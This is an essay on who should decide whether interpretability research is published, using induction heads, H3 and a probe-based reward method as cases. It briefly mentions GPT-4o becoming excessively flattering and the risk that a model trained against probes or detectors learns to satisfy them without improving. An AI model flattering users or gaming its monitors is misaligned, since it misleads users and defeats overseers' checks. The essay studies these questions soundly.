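# Who should decide whether interpretability research is published: the researcher, the organisation or the field

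## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a program made up mostly of numbers, billions of them in a large network, which a training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Their developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). When someone works out one of these mechanisms, others could use the result to make AI systems safer, and perhaps also more powerful. Interpretability researchers have disagreed openly since 2023 about how widely to share such results, and it is a further and harder question who should make that decision.

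Ordinary software does not raise the problem in the same way, because a person wrote each of its steps. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) repeats a comparison made by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems are grown more than built, much as a gardener chooses the light and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover the actual internal steps, while other branches may only identify which parts of an input mattered for an answer. This work is far from finished. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

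### One finding, two uses

Language models continue a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model tends to continue with "sat on the mat". It has picked up a pattern from the given text without further training. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and it is why a user can show a chatbot two examples of a task and get a third back.

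*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced the copying to a pair of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "sat" is marked "preceded by cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", an induction head matches that token against the marks, finds "sat" and raises its probability as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it is a small algorithm rather than a memorised table of common phrases.

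Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In-context learning improved sharply just as induction heads formed, and small models lost much of this ability when the team switched the heads off. For large models the team had only correlations, as they acknowledged. The evidence has since become somewhat firmer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of test on three models of between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse, while switching off an equal number of other heads had little effect. The task was artificial, though, and these models are small by current standards. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically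 how training produces these heads in a simplified case.

Someone might hesitate to publish a finding like this because it can help improve language models as well as make them safer. Olsson and colleagues studied the mechanism for safety reasons. A model that learns from its context is harder to predict after a long context, and abilities that appear abruptly during training could include dangerous ones, so it is worth knowing what happens inside the model when they appear. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the copying task to find and repair a weakness in a rival design for language models. Both groups relied on the same description of the same mechanism. The overlap extends beyond this case, because Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other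 practical goals, and they list both closer control and better network design among those goals.

Researchers describe the two uses with the words "capabilities" and "alignment". Capabilities are what an AI system can do. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several current meanings of "alignment", including one in which a system counts as aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it. Aligning a system in that sense means making it better at its tasks, so the contrast with capabilities almost disappears. A claim that a result "helps alignment more than capabilities" therefore means little unless its author says which meaning of alignment is intended.

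How much interpretability helps in practice is still unsettled. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some developers of the most advanced models now use it to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor models as they run, but it is unclear how well the newer techniques compare with simpler ones.

A capability externality is an unintended contribution that safety research makes to the power of AI systems. It is one kind of information hazard ("infohazard" on internet forums), a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Because the hazard comes from true information, checking a hazardous result more carefully does not make it safer to share, and may make it more useful to everyone, including the people its author worries about.

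### Spring 2023

Nate Soares (2023) raised this worry in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He still supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay in the open indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but expected it to stumble on them before it succeeded. He left researchers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves.

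On 21 April two alignment researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, followed with a longer post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023). They noted that two recent capabilities papers had cited the induction-heads work as a core motivation, and they printed the opinions of five colleagues, who disagreed. One thought it clearly good to publish almost everything. Another wanted researchers to start setting up vetting and non-disclosure agreements before they needed them. Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability was the right category, because basic machine learning research in general raises the same worry. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-heads paper, cared more about which research people choose to do in the first place and was wary of secrecy. Soares wrote that, if he had magic powers of coordination, he would create a large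 community that shared freely within itself and kept its results from the wider world.

By July, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) had cited both posts as part of a growing body of opinion that the field was not entirely harmless. The argument was mostly about how much to publish.

### Degrees of publication

Suppose a junior employee of an AI company, working with three co-authors, finds out how the company's model keeps track of instructions from much earlier in a conversation. The finding could help a safety team notice when the model is about to lose an instruction, but it could also help an engineer build a model with a longer memory. She doesn't know that a university group is a few months away from the same result.

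A researcher can choose a result's circulation level, meaning how widely she shares it. Hobbhahn and Chan describe four levels, in order of rising effort and readership. She can send a private document to a small circle of people she trusts to keep it confidential, which usually leaves out newcomers to the field. She can post the finding on LessWrong or its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. Anyone can read it there, though Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that no other public venue has so high a share of readers who care about alignment. She can put a paper on arXiv, the open archive of preprints, and she will have to if she wants academics to recognise the work, since most of them do not count blog posts as research. Or she can submit to a leading conference, which brings more reputation and a much more mixed audience.

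Moving from a private document to a forum is a bigger step than moving from a forum to somewhere more public. A researcher who shares a private document knows who her readers are and can ask them to keep quiet. On a forum she doesn't know who they are, and wider publication changes only how many there are and what they are likely to want. Her choice of venue also doesn't determine who ends up reading the work. Hobbhahn and Chan mention Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later learns to solve the problem in general. The work circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

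A researcher can share a finding more widely later, but she can hardly make it less public. Once it is on the internet, readers have downloaded it, archive sites may have kept copies, and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. If she holds the finding back this month, she can still release it next month, though others lose whatever they would have done with it in between. This asymmetry is the main reason Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution by default.

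They recommend differential publishing rather than blanket secrecy, which means deciding how widely to circulate each result by weighing its expected benefit against its expected harm. A result with high potential to advance capabilities goes at first to a few trusted people and organisations, while one with low potential circulates widely. As a rough guide, they think that basic insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to changes in design or training. Techniques that only detect whether a network contains certain information carry less, and another example of a known kind of mechanism carries very little. The junior employee's finding is hard to place on this scale because it is a single mechanism but bears on how to build a model.

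They suggest that someone in her position ask a more senior person. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether the senior person is giving an opinion or making a binding decision.

### Four meanings of "who decides"

The phrase "who decides" conflates at least four questions, the simplest of which is who is able to publish. The junior employee, each of her co-authors and any colleague with access to their files can post the finding tonight. The company can publish it under its own name. The university group can publish its own version as soon as the work is done, without ever having heard of hers. Near-simultaneous discovery happens in this field. Amodei recalls that Anthropic found "in parallel with others" that sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, could separate the tangled concepts inside a language model. Keeping a result private therefore requires everyone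 who could release it to hold it back. The company can cut off an employee's access to its files, but it has no control over the university group.

A person can have a duty to weigh the consequences without having any say in the outcome. If the junior employee sees that her finding would help to build a stronger model, she arguably ought to tell her manager, even if the choice is entirely the manager's. The duty also varies with what is at stake. Hobbhahn and Chan tell people on a first project without a mentor not to worry much, because such a project is very unlikely to do great harm. The people weighing the consequences also have interests of their own. Publication is the most obvious way for a newcomer to get noticed, and her employer may have a product in mind. Anthropic, for example, intends to apply interpretability commercially for a competitive advantage, according to Amodei.

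Decision authority is the recognised right to decide whether a result is published. It depends on other people accepting it, through a contract, a custom or a law, so someone can have it without being able to enforce it. Suppose a company tells its team to keep a finding private, and one co-author posts it on a forum anyway. If his contract gives the decision to the company, he had no right to publish, even though he was able to. Now suppose everyone at the company obeys, but a university group independently publishes the same finding. The company's decision was valid and nobody broke a rule, but the finding is still public.

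That leaves the question of who answers for the result. If an engineer elsewhere uses the finding to build a dangerous system, someone may have to explain, apologise, resign or pay, and that person need not be the one who approved the release. Long author lists make responsibility harder to assign. Olsson and colleagues number 26, all at Anthropic, so a reader with a complaint knows which company to contact. Sharkey and colleagues number 29 and come from companies, universities and non-profits. A note at the front of their review warns that its views need not be those of any individual author or institution, which is reasonable for a survey of opinions but leaves a reader unsure whom to hold accountable for any particular view.

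Arguments about publication often shift from one of these meanings to another. The junior employee understands the finding better than anyone, which is a reason to have her weigh the consequences, but an argument that her judgement should be final needs a further premise. Nobody could stop her from posting the finding, but that doesn't show she has a right to post it. If the company would bear the blame, it has a good reason to want the last word, but that isn't a reason to think it would judge well.

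The candidates that repeatedly come up for making the decision are the individual researcher, the organisation and the wider field. In this example, "the researcher" is four people, who may disagree. The organisation here is a company, but elsewhere it might be a university or a non-profit. The field is the people who work on interpretability and on AI safety generally, acting through shared norms or a body they set up for the purpose. The university group belongs to the field and not to the company. For a researcher who works alone, with no employer, the only candidates are herself and the field.

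## What publication can gain and what it can cost

Whoever decides whether to publish the junior employee's finding needs some idea of how much publication would help safety researchers, how much it would help people who build stronger models, and how soon someone else would publish the same thing. Any harm or benefit that would occur just as soon if she didn't publish should not affect the decision.

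### The gains

Publication lets more people work on a problem. A safety researcher at another company can't build on a mechanism she has never heard of, and she may spend months rediscovering it. There is some evidence that interpretability findings reach people outside the field. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 138 people in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Among those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. The survey defined interpretability broadly, including studies of how models behave as well as studies of their internals, so findings about mechanisms alone may reach fewer people outside the field.

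Publication also brings criticism. An author who expects strangers to read her work has a reason to check it, and those readers may find errors she missed. Because Olsson and colleagues published their work on induction heads, later researchers could test their claim on other models. A trusted circle provides some of the same scrutiny, but its members probably share many of the author's assumptions.

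Publication also attracts recruits, because people join fields they can read about. Some recruits will care more about performance than about safety, but they would have published something anyway, and that work may well have aimed directly at making models stronger.

Someone who expects interpretability to succeed through one great insight will tend to think secrecy does little harm. Secrecy looks much more harmful if success depends on good software, because software improves when many people use it, report its faults and adapt it to new models. Current tools still need much improvement. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that users need a deep understanding of a model's internals and familiarity with specialised libraries. Most methods also need direct access to the model's parameters, which companies usually keep to themselves for their strongest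 models. A public tool therefore helps outsiders mainly with openly released models. Only the owners can apply it to closed models, and they also have the most use for a gain in capabilities.

### The costs

A finding can itself be an improvement, for instance if a change that makes a network easier to read also makes it more efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case in 2023. More often, a finding gives somebody else an idea for a better design. It can also speed up ordinary engineering, since a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs less trial and error to teach it. A published detector for bad behaviour can lose its value if developers train their models against it. People can also use knowledge of a model's internals to weaken its safeguards.

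Some effects of publication are easier to observe than others. A researcher who takes an idea from a paper usually cites it, but an engineer who uses one to fix a training run a week sooner leaves no public trace. Citation studies will therefore miss some of the harm. They will also miss some of the benefit, since a safety team inside a company may not disclose what it uses either.

### H3 and the induction heads

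The best-known example of an idea passing from interpretability to capabilities is H3, an alternative to the transformer that Fu and colleagues published in December 2022. Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads compare each token with the others in the text. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. State space models instead keep a running summary that they update at each token. They need less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

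Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a model reads 30 tokens that include a special marker, sees the marker again at the end, and has to produce the token that followed it the first time. A two-layer attention model scored 100%, while Gated State Spaces, an existing state space design, scored 6.8%, where guessing would give 5%. In the other task, associative recall, the model has to store several pairs and supply the missing half of one. The existing state space designs also fell short on this task. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs could not reliably retain a token that followed a particular event, or compare tokens from different places in a text. They built H3 to do both, and it scored 100% on one task and 99.8% on the other.

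This carried over to real text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Among models of about 125 million parameters with identical training, Gated State Spaces had a perplexity of 24.0, H3 had 21.0 and a transformer had 20.6, so the repair had closed most of the gap. With two ordinary attention layers added, H3 reached 19.6 and Gated State Spaces reached 19.8, both better than the transformer. In these hybrids, the part of H3's design that came from studying induction heads lowered perplexity by only 0.2 points.

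Fu and colleagues' work still owes something to interpretability. They cite Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning, which is why they thought the tasks worth solving. But they credit associative recall to a different source, so they might have found the weakness without the induction-heads work, perhaps somewhat later.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, started an argument over how much such cases show. The post predicted that neither H3 nor Hyena, a successor whose creators also thanked interpretability researchers, would bring powerful AI much closer. But its author, who had thought the downsides of publishing were mostly theoretical, now took them more seriously. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, and that none of these, as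 far as the commenter knew, had contributed to a leading model. The commenter did not find this entirely reassuring. Few improvements last, so each case is weak evidence, and a single improvement that did last could matter a great deal.

Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads also directly influenced how Mamba, a state space model that came after H3, updates its running summary. This is evidence that the influence extended further than the commenters could see, but it doesn't show how much worse Mamba would have been without it.

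### How common is this?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that such cases are common. One of his examples, like the junior employee's finding, concerns how models handle long texts. A transformer needs to represent the order of its tokens, and early designs gave each position a fixed code. By studying transformers and what they had learned, researchers saw the limits of these codes and found better ones, which helped make today's very long context windows possible. Potts also says that sustained study of attention, including odd values and tokens that attract disproportionate attention, led to numerous fundamental improvements.

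Potts counts informal, exploratory analysis as interpretability, though he acknowledges that the field is known for more structured work. A narrower definition would exclude many of his examples. The definition matters just as much to critics of publication. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* uses DeepMind's Chinchilla result as its example of a dangerous insight. That result is about how model size should grow with available computing power, and many people would not call it interpretability at all. Both sides also had some reason to make interpretability's influence on capabilities look large, because Potts was defending his field against sceptics who would see that influence as an achievement, while critics in the forum debates held it against the field.

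Mosbach and colleagues traced influence more systematically, building a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2023. They used an automatic label for influential citations to find papers outside interpretability and analysis that drew heavily on the field's ten most-cited papers. Over a third of these proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, 28 showed no heavy influence from any interpretability paper. The new methods included ways to reduce social bias, so the share of papers proposing them does not measure capability gains. The network also left out the main machine learning conferences as starting points, along with forum and company posts, where much mechanistic work appears. On this evidence, interpretability research regularly contributes to new methods but has not driven the most influential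 work.

More recent cases are similarly mixed. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2025 robotics project that traced which training demonstrations hurt performance and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. They also report that plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods on one benchmark for steering language models.

This may change, partly because some researchers want it to. Orgad and colleagues propose that the field judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, and they count better performance among the worthwhile results. If reviewers adopted this standard, authors would have a reason to seek and demonstrate capability gains. Gains produced on purpose would no longer be externalities, and authors could hardly claim not to have foreseen them.

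### Features as rewards

In February 2026 a team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a method that uses interpretability directly in training, in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards those that score well. This works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Scoring a long factual answer requires looking up each claim, and having a large model do this thousands of times is expensive. The Goodfire method instead takes the scores from the model's own internal activity.

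They worked with Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The team then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict Gemini's verdicts. When the probes flag a claim as probably false, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains Gemma to produce ones that score well. In use, the full system generates 32 attempts at each repair and uses the same probes to choose among them.

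The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes unprompted. The repairs themselves contributed 13, and the other 35 came from placing them in the answer as Gemma wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. Without the inserted repairs, Gemma made almost exactly as many claims per answer as before, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other standard tests moved by a point or less. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, which is a reason for caution, although the team checked samples by hand.

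The price would probably interest a developer most. Scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818. The team estimated that using Gemini with web search for the same steps would have cost around $344,064, or 90 times as much.

It is hard to say whether publishing this method is a benefit or a harm. A model that makes fewer false claims is safer to rely on and easier to sell. The method may also be useful well beyond false claims, because any developer of stronger models would like a cheap way to score work that software can't check. Prasad and colleagues hope to try it on flattery and needlessly long code. When they scored the model's attempts with a frozen copy of the original model, they found no sign that it was learning to satisfy the probes without improving, but they think more training might change the result.

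With H3, a different research group used the finding several months later. Here the same people made the finding and applied it, so nobody had a chance to publish the understanding and hold back the application. Goodfire published more practical work of this kind from April to June 2026, on tracing bad behaviour to training data and on shaping, before training starts, what a model will learn.

### Do the two uses rise together?

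Hobbhahn and Chan thought a result's potential to advance capabilities is likely proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because both come from a better understanding of the network. On this view, the small effect of interpretability on capabilities so far is not reassuring, because it may only mean that the field is not yet good enough to affect anything.

If the claim were strictly true, it would undermine their own advice. Suppose a result that yields an amount of understanding *u* does *s* × *u* of good through safety and *c* × *u* of harm through capabilities, where *s* and *c* are the same for every result. Its net value is (*s* − *c*) × *u*, which has the same sign for every result, so one should publish everything if *s* is larger than *c* and nothing if it is smaller. Differential publishing makes sense only if the ratio of benefit to harm varies between results, or at least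 between the audiences they reach.

In his reply, Casper gave one reason to think it does vary. Many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them worse at their tasks. His examples include splitting a network into modules, forcing its computation through a bottleneck, and compressing it. He allowed for exceptions, such as methods that edit what a model has stored, and thought it might be especially important to publish a technique that does worsen performance.

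His point is a good one about techniques that change a network, but it applies less to findings about networks that already exist. Researchers didn't have to make a transformer worse to discover induction heads, and the description was useful to the designers of H3 because it explained something transformers did well. *Features as Rewards* challenges his point in another way, since the trained model became more truthful while its performance elsewhere hardly changed.

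Potts gives another reason to doubt proportionality, which is that he could list capability improvements from interpretability but, in August 2025, did not think he could yet point to a success for safety. When the chatbot model GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internals to find or fix the problem. Some developers now use interpretability alongside their alignment tests, so his assessment may already be somewhat out of date.

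If the ratio does vary, it would help to know what it varies with. *The risk-reward tradeoff* suggests that finding out what an AI system values is much safer than finding out how it plans, since knowledge of planning could improve planning. It also suggests that a detailed account of how one network does one kind of arithmetic will probably not help anyone build a better network. Both guesses are plausible, but nobody has tested them. The second may not hold when a mechanism is common to many models. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in model after model, which made a detailed account of that one mechanism useful to designers elsewhere. How general a result is may therefore be a better guide to its risk than how narrow its subject sounds.

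### What a delay is worth

Withholding a result buys time until someone else finds it. Suppose five other groups would each find the junior employee's result at a rate of 0.2 a year, independently of one another, and that whoever finds it publishes it. Any one group would take five years on average. The chance that a given group has not found it after *t* years is e^(−0.2*t*). The chance that none of the five has is this number multiplied by itself five times, or e^(−*t*), so the average wait for the first of them is

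1 / (5 × 0.2) = 1 year.

The time to rediscovery varies widely around the average. There is a 50% chance that someone else rediscovers the finding within about eight months, and a 14% chance that it stays secret for more than two years. Because rediscovery will sometimes cut a temporary embargo short, the average delay is less than the planned one. If she plans to wait six months and then publish, the average delay is a little under five months.

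In this simple model, the likelihood that someone else will find a result anyway makes the decision to publish matter less, but it isn't a reason to publish, though people often cite it as one. If earlier publication does *b* of good and *c* of harm for each year gained, the net benefit of withholding is (*c* − *b*) times the expected delay. Faster rediscovery shortens the delay and brings the net benefit closer to zero, but it can't make a harmful publication beneficial.

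The argument is stronger if some of the other groups would keep the result to themselves. Suppose two of the five are companies that would build it into their products without publishing, and the other three would publish. The first outside group still finds the result after a year on average, but the public has to wait for one of the three, which takes an average of 1 / (3 × 0.2) years, or about 20 months. Withholding then delays safety researchers longer than it delays the first developer to find the result. *The risk-reward tradeoff* suggests that commercially minded researchers probably vastly outnumber safety-minded ones. If so, this version may be more realistic.

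The assumption of a steady, independent rate is also too simple, because discoveries tend to cluster when a new tool or a related result makes them feasible, as the parallel work on sparse autoencoders suggests. A result may stay private for weeks if it depends on a tool everyone has just acquired, or for years if it depends on an unusual question or on access to a model nobody else has.

AI agents, which can write and run experiments with little supervision, may increase the rate by making existing groups faster and by letting more groups attempt the work. If they doubled each group's rate, the average delay would fall from a year to six months. If they also raised the number of groups from five to twenty, the delay would fall to about six and a half weeks. But agents that take over half of a group's work can at most double its speed, because the other half takes as long as before. If the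 hard part is thinking of the question, agents that only run experiments won't help much.

The evidence from 2026 is suggestive at best. In *Features as Rewards*, an AI model did fact-checking that would have taken people a great deal of work, but people had designed the study and specified that step in advance. Goodfire lists 17 pieces of research from the start of 2026 to 11 June, not counting a summary of one of them, compared with 5 in the same period of 2025, but hiring could explain the whole increase. A better test would give AI agents the question behind an unpublished finding and measure how often and how quickly they reach the answer.

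### Who is in a position to know

The researcher knows whether a finding took an afternoon with a standard method or a year of failed attempts, which is useful evidence about how soon others will reach it. She also knows how much she trusts the result. She is much less likely to know what it would be worth to an engineer who works on a different kind of model. Her own record won't help her much in judging the rare results that matter most. If one result in 200 had serious consequences, someone who had published 20 would have about a 90% chance of none of hers having done so.

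Her employer can find out some of what she can only guess. A company with enough computing power can try the finding in a training run and measure the capability gain. It can also ask its own safety team whether the finding catches failures that simpler tests miss. It could run the agent test too, although giving agents the right question would make rediscovery look easier than it is. It knows rather little about how much the finding would help safety work elsewhere. It also stands to profit if the capability gain stays private, so outsiders have reason to be wary of any estimate it doesn't let them check.

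Each of the other groups knows how close it is to the same result, but none can work out the rate of rediscovery alone, because it depends on all of them. The university group also has no reason to announce what it will finish in a few months. Outside safety researchers are the best judges of whether they would use the finding, but someone has to ask them, and a question precise enough to get a useful answer may reveal the finding.

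## The case for the individual researcher

When Soares left researchers to weigh the costs and benefits of publishing for themselves, he wrote that "it's not my tradeoff to make".

He could have meant that researchers have a duty to think before they publish, which almost everyone in the debate accepts, or that the decision is theirs by right and others should accept it. The rest of what he wrote fits the first reading better. He encouraged researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities, which is advice about how to choose. He would also replace individual choice with a closed community if he could, so he is hardly claiming that individual choice is the best arrangement.

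The case for giving authors the final say needs more than his remark. It can be put as four premises:

1. Results differ too much for a blanket rule to suit them all.
2. The author knows her own result better than anyone else does.
3. Nobody else has a recognised right to decide.
4. An author can't hand over responsibility for what she publishes.

Hobbhahn and Chan accept the first premise, that results vary, which is why they recommend differential publishing. This variety is a reason to judge each result separately, but it leaves open who should judge, because a manager or a committee could also do this.

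### What authors know

The decision to publish depends mostly on what other people will do with a result, and that can be hard to tell even afterwards. Two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued about whether Chris Olah's interpretability articles, some of which had been public for years, help people become better machine learning engineers. They considered a survey asking good engineers for the ten most useful things to read. One commenter put the chance that any of Olah's interpretability pieces would make the list at about 20%, while the other was willing to bet as if it were between a third and a half. An author deciding before publication has even less to go on. Another commenter expected that it would often take years after an insight came out for people to learn which use it favours.

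Authors may also misjudge the result itself. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, described many conversations with people who had ideas they considered too dangerous to share. When they did share an idea, it had often been in the machine learning literature for several years, with mixed evidence that it worked. Someone who doesn't intend to pursue an idea has little reason to spend days checking whether it is new, and nobody else can check an idea they haven't heard. Even an obvious idea that is missing from the literature may not be new, because researchers rarely publish failures and several PhD students may already have tried it and given up.

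This evidence is one person's experience, and it is probably skewed, because people with the most worrying ideas would have been the least willing to tell Beren about them. It also mostly concerns untested ideas, whereas the junior employee has experiments behind her finding. But the point about feedback still applies to her. She will never learn whether publishing would have done any harm if she withholds the finding, and she will learn only a little if she publishes, since an engineer who uses it inside a company is unlikely to tell her. Authors seldom find out when they were wrong about publishing, which is how people usually get better at this kind of judgement.

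Beren proposed a demanding test for calling an idea an infohazard. It requires strong evidence that the idea advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works on real systems at scale. The idea must also be new to the field and have no bearing on safety. Hardly any interpretability finding would meet the last condition, so under this test researchers would publish nearly everything. A researcher working alone could seldom show that an idea works at scale either, because she would need a great deal of computing power and would have to do the capabilities work herself. One critic doubted that known ideas are harmless, because somebody has probably already proposed whatever will lead to the next big advance and it hasn't caught on, so drawing attention to it could still matter.

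### Who already has a say

A researcher with no employer, funder or co-authors can reasonably say that nobody else has a right to decide. A junior employee probably can't. If her contract makes her work confidential, the company has the right to decide. Her co-authors have a claim too, because journals and conferences generally expect every author to approve a paper before submission, so any author can block the joint paper. But this requirement applies only to the paper, and any of them could still describe its idea in a blog post.

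Even a researcher working alone has less authority than her freedom to publish suggests. If nobody may stop her, she is free to publish, but it doesn't follow that others must accept her decision as right, or that the field couldn't reasonably set up a body to review such decisions.

Academic freedom gives some authors a stronger claim, because universities have explicitly recognised it. The best-known text in the United States is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors drew up with an association of colleges. It entitles teachers to full freedom in research and in publishing the results, as long as they perform their other academic duties adequately. The stated reason is that universities exist for the common good, which depends on people being free to search for the truth and explain what they find. The university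 group working towards the junior employee's result could appeal to this principle, but she could not, because it protects only academics. Even for academics, the Statement makes a partial exception for research done for money, which should rest on an understanding with the university.

If academics may publish freely because publication serves the common good, that freedom is harder to defend when a result would do serious harm. A defender can reply that officials with the power to block dangerous results would sooner or later block embarrassing ones, so it is better to protect both. This seems to me a good argument against giving a university president a veto, but a much weaker one against expecting an author to consult someone before publishing.

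Researchers can also be free to publish and still have a duty to think first. According to FAS's *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, the analyst Dallas Boyd wanted scientists and journalists to adopt an ethic of self-restraint about information that terrorists could use, and preferred this to new legal limits on what they may publish. The law then leaves the choice with the author, and her colleagues expect her to make it carefully. How well this works depends on her judgement and motives.

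### What authors stand to gain

Hobbhahn and Chan point out that publications matter more than almost anything else to an academic career. They also think that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. The other benefits of a large readership are either vaguer, such as attracting people to the field, or personal, such as citations. This complicates the case for the individual researcher, because moving from a specialist forum to a leading conference may add little benefit to alignment while greatly helping the author's career.

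Colleagues can influence her too. In the comments on the same post, one person suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team felt substantial pressure to produce work that excited the people around them, which would often mean work connected to capabilities. Another thought the team was probably almost completely free to choose its research directions. Neither claimed inside knowledge. Nanda worried about the field as a whole, and wrote that he would be sad if the high-status thing to do in interpretability became making models better.

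Casper suggested that people who do risky work should have no stake in the resulting profits. If the junior employee owns shares in her company, she would have to sell them. That would remove a bias towards keeping valuable findings secret, since the company gains most if its competitors don't have them. But her career would still give her a reason to publish, so she might be more inclined to publish than before.

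Researchers can also be rewarded for caution. Beren argues that claiming to have a dangerous idea makes someone look brilliant and responsible, and that nobody can show the idea is worthless while it stays secret. One of Hobbhahn and Chan's commenters thought that LessWrong rewards caution about capabilities more than is reasonable. An academic may therefore gain by publishing too much, while someone whose reputation depends on alignment forums may gain by publishing too little, so no single correction would suit all authors' estimates.

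### Whether responsibility can be handed over

If the junior employee expects her finding to do serious harm and her manager approves its release anyway, the manager's approval doesn't clear her of all blame. The fourth premise is right to that extent, but it mainly supports a right to refuse. She should not have to write up a result, or put her name to it, if she believes releasing it would be seriously wrong.

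A researcher's responsibility for her work gives much less support to a right to publish over other people's objections. Her three co-authors are responsible for the work too, and if responsibility gave each of them the final say, one could insist on release while another insisted on secrecy. If the finding reveals a danger in a product that people already use, silence may itself do harm. But her reason for speaking would then be the public's need to know about the danger, which would apply equally to a colleague who had no part in the research.

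Casper and Nanda would rather researchers exercised this responsibility earlier, when choosing what to work on. Nanda thinks research that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing, because the researcher could work on something with a clearer benefit. Casper adds that hazardous work carries risks of misuse and copying. A researcher who avoids such a project never has to decide whether to publish it. But Nanda acknowledges that such projects can be hard to identify in advance.

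### Newcomers

Some people who want to enter the field worry so much about causing harm that they can't get started. Nanda tells them more bluntly than Hobbhahn and Chan do not to worry. He thinks an unmentored first project probably won't produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities, so newcomers should focus on learning and finding out whether they enjoy the work.

This advice is sensible, but it depends on beginners rarely producing anything dangerous. It doesn't require them to judge their own results well, and in effect they don't have to try. It also dates from 2023, and a beginner with AI agents can attempt much more now. The advice doesn't fit the junior employee well either, since she has three co-authors and access to a company's own model.

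Nanda suggests that established researchers ask whether a result would directly help someone who works on capabilities, without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thinks tracing indirect effects, such as a basic insight that someone else later builds on, is too hard and too paralysing. The line between direct and indirect effects is not very clear. Nanda gives induction heads as an example of a direct effect, but the designers of H3 built on a description of a mechanism, which looks a lot like the indirect effects he would ignore.

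The worry extended beyond beginners. In October 2023 the essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* complained that people could describe almost anything as speeding up AI, and that this was paralysing the alignment community. Slowing AI down gives researchers more time to make it safe, but the essay argued that delay had started to take precedence over safety itself.

One researcher who replied to the essay described deciding case by case what to publish and what to withhold. The researcher found this stressful and expected never to know which decisions had been right, but still thought it far better than a blanket policy. Some of the withheld ideas, if true, would be important, and others would have to discover them on the way to advanced AI. The researcher planned to keep thinking about such ideas in private and to discuss each one freely once somebody else had published it. This provides some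 slow feedback, because an idea that never appears elsewhere may not have been so important, but it also means that safety researchers who could have used the idea have to wait.

Another researcher described showing some work to perhaps five or twenty people at first, because the researcher was very unsure whether it would help alignment more than capabilities. Readers might also mistake the solution to a narrow problem for a solution to alignment as a whole. An author who asked only whether her result would make models stronger would miss this second danger.

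### The case for silence

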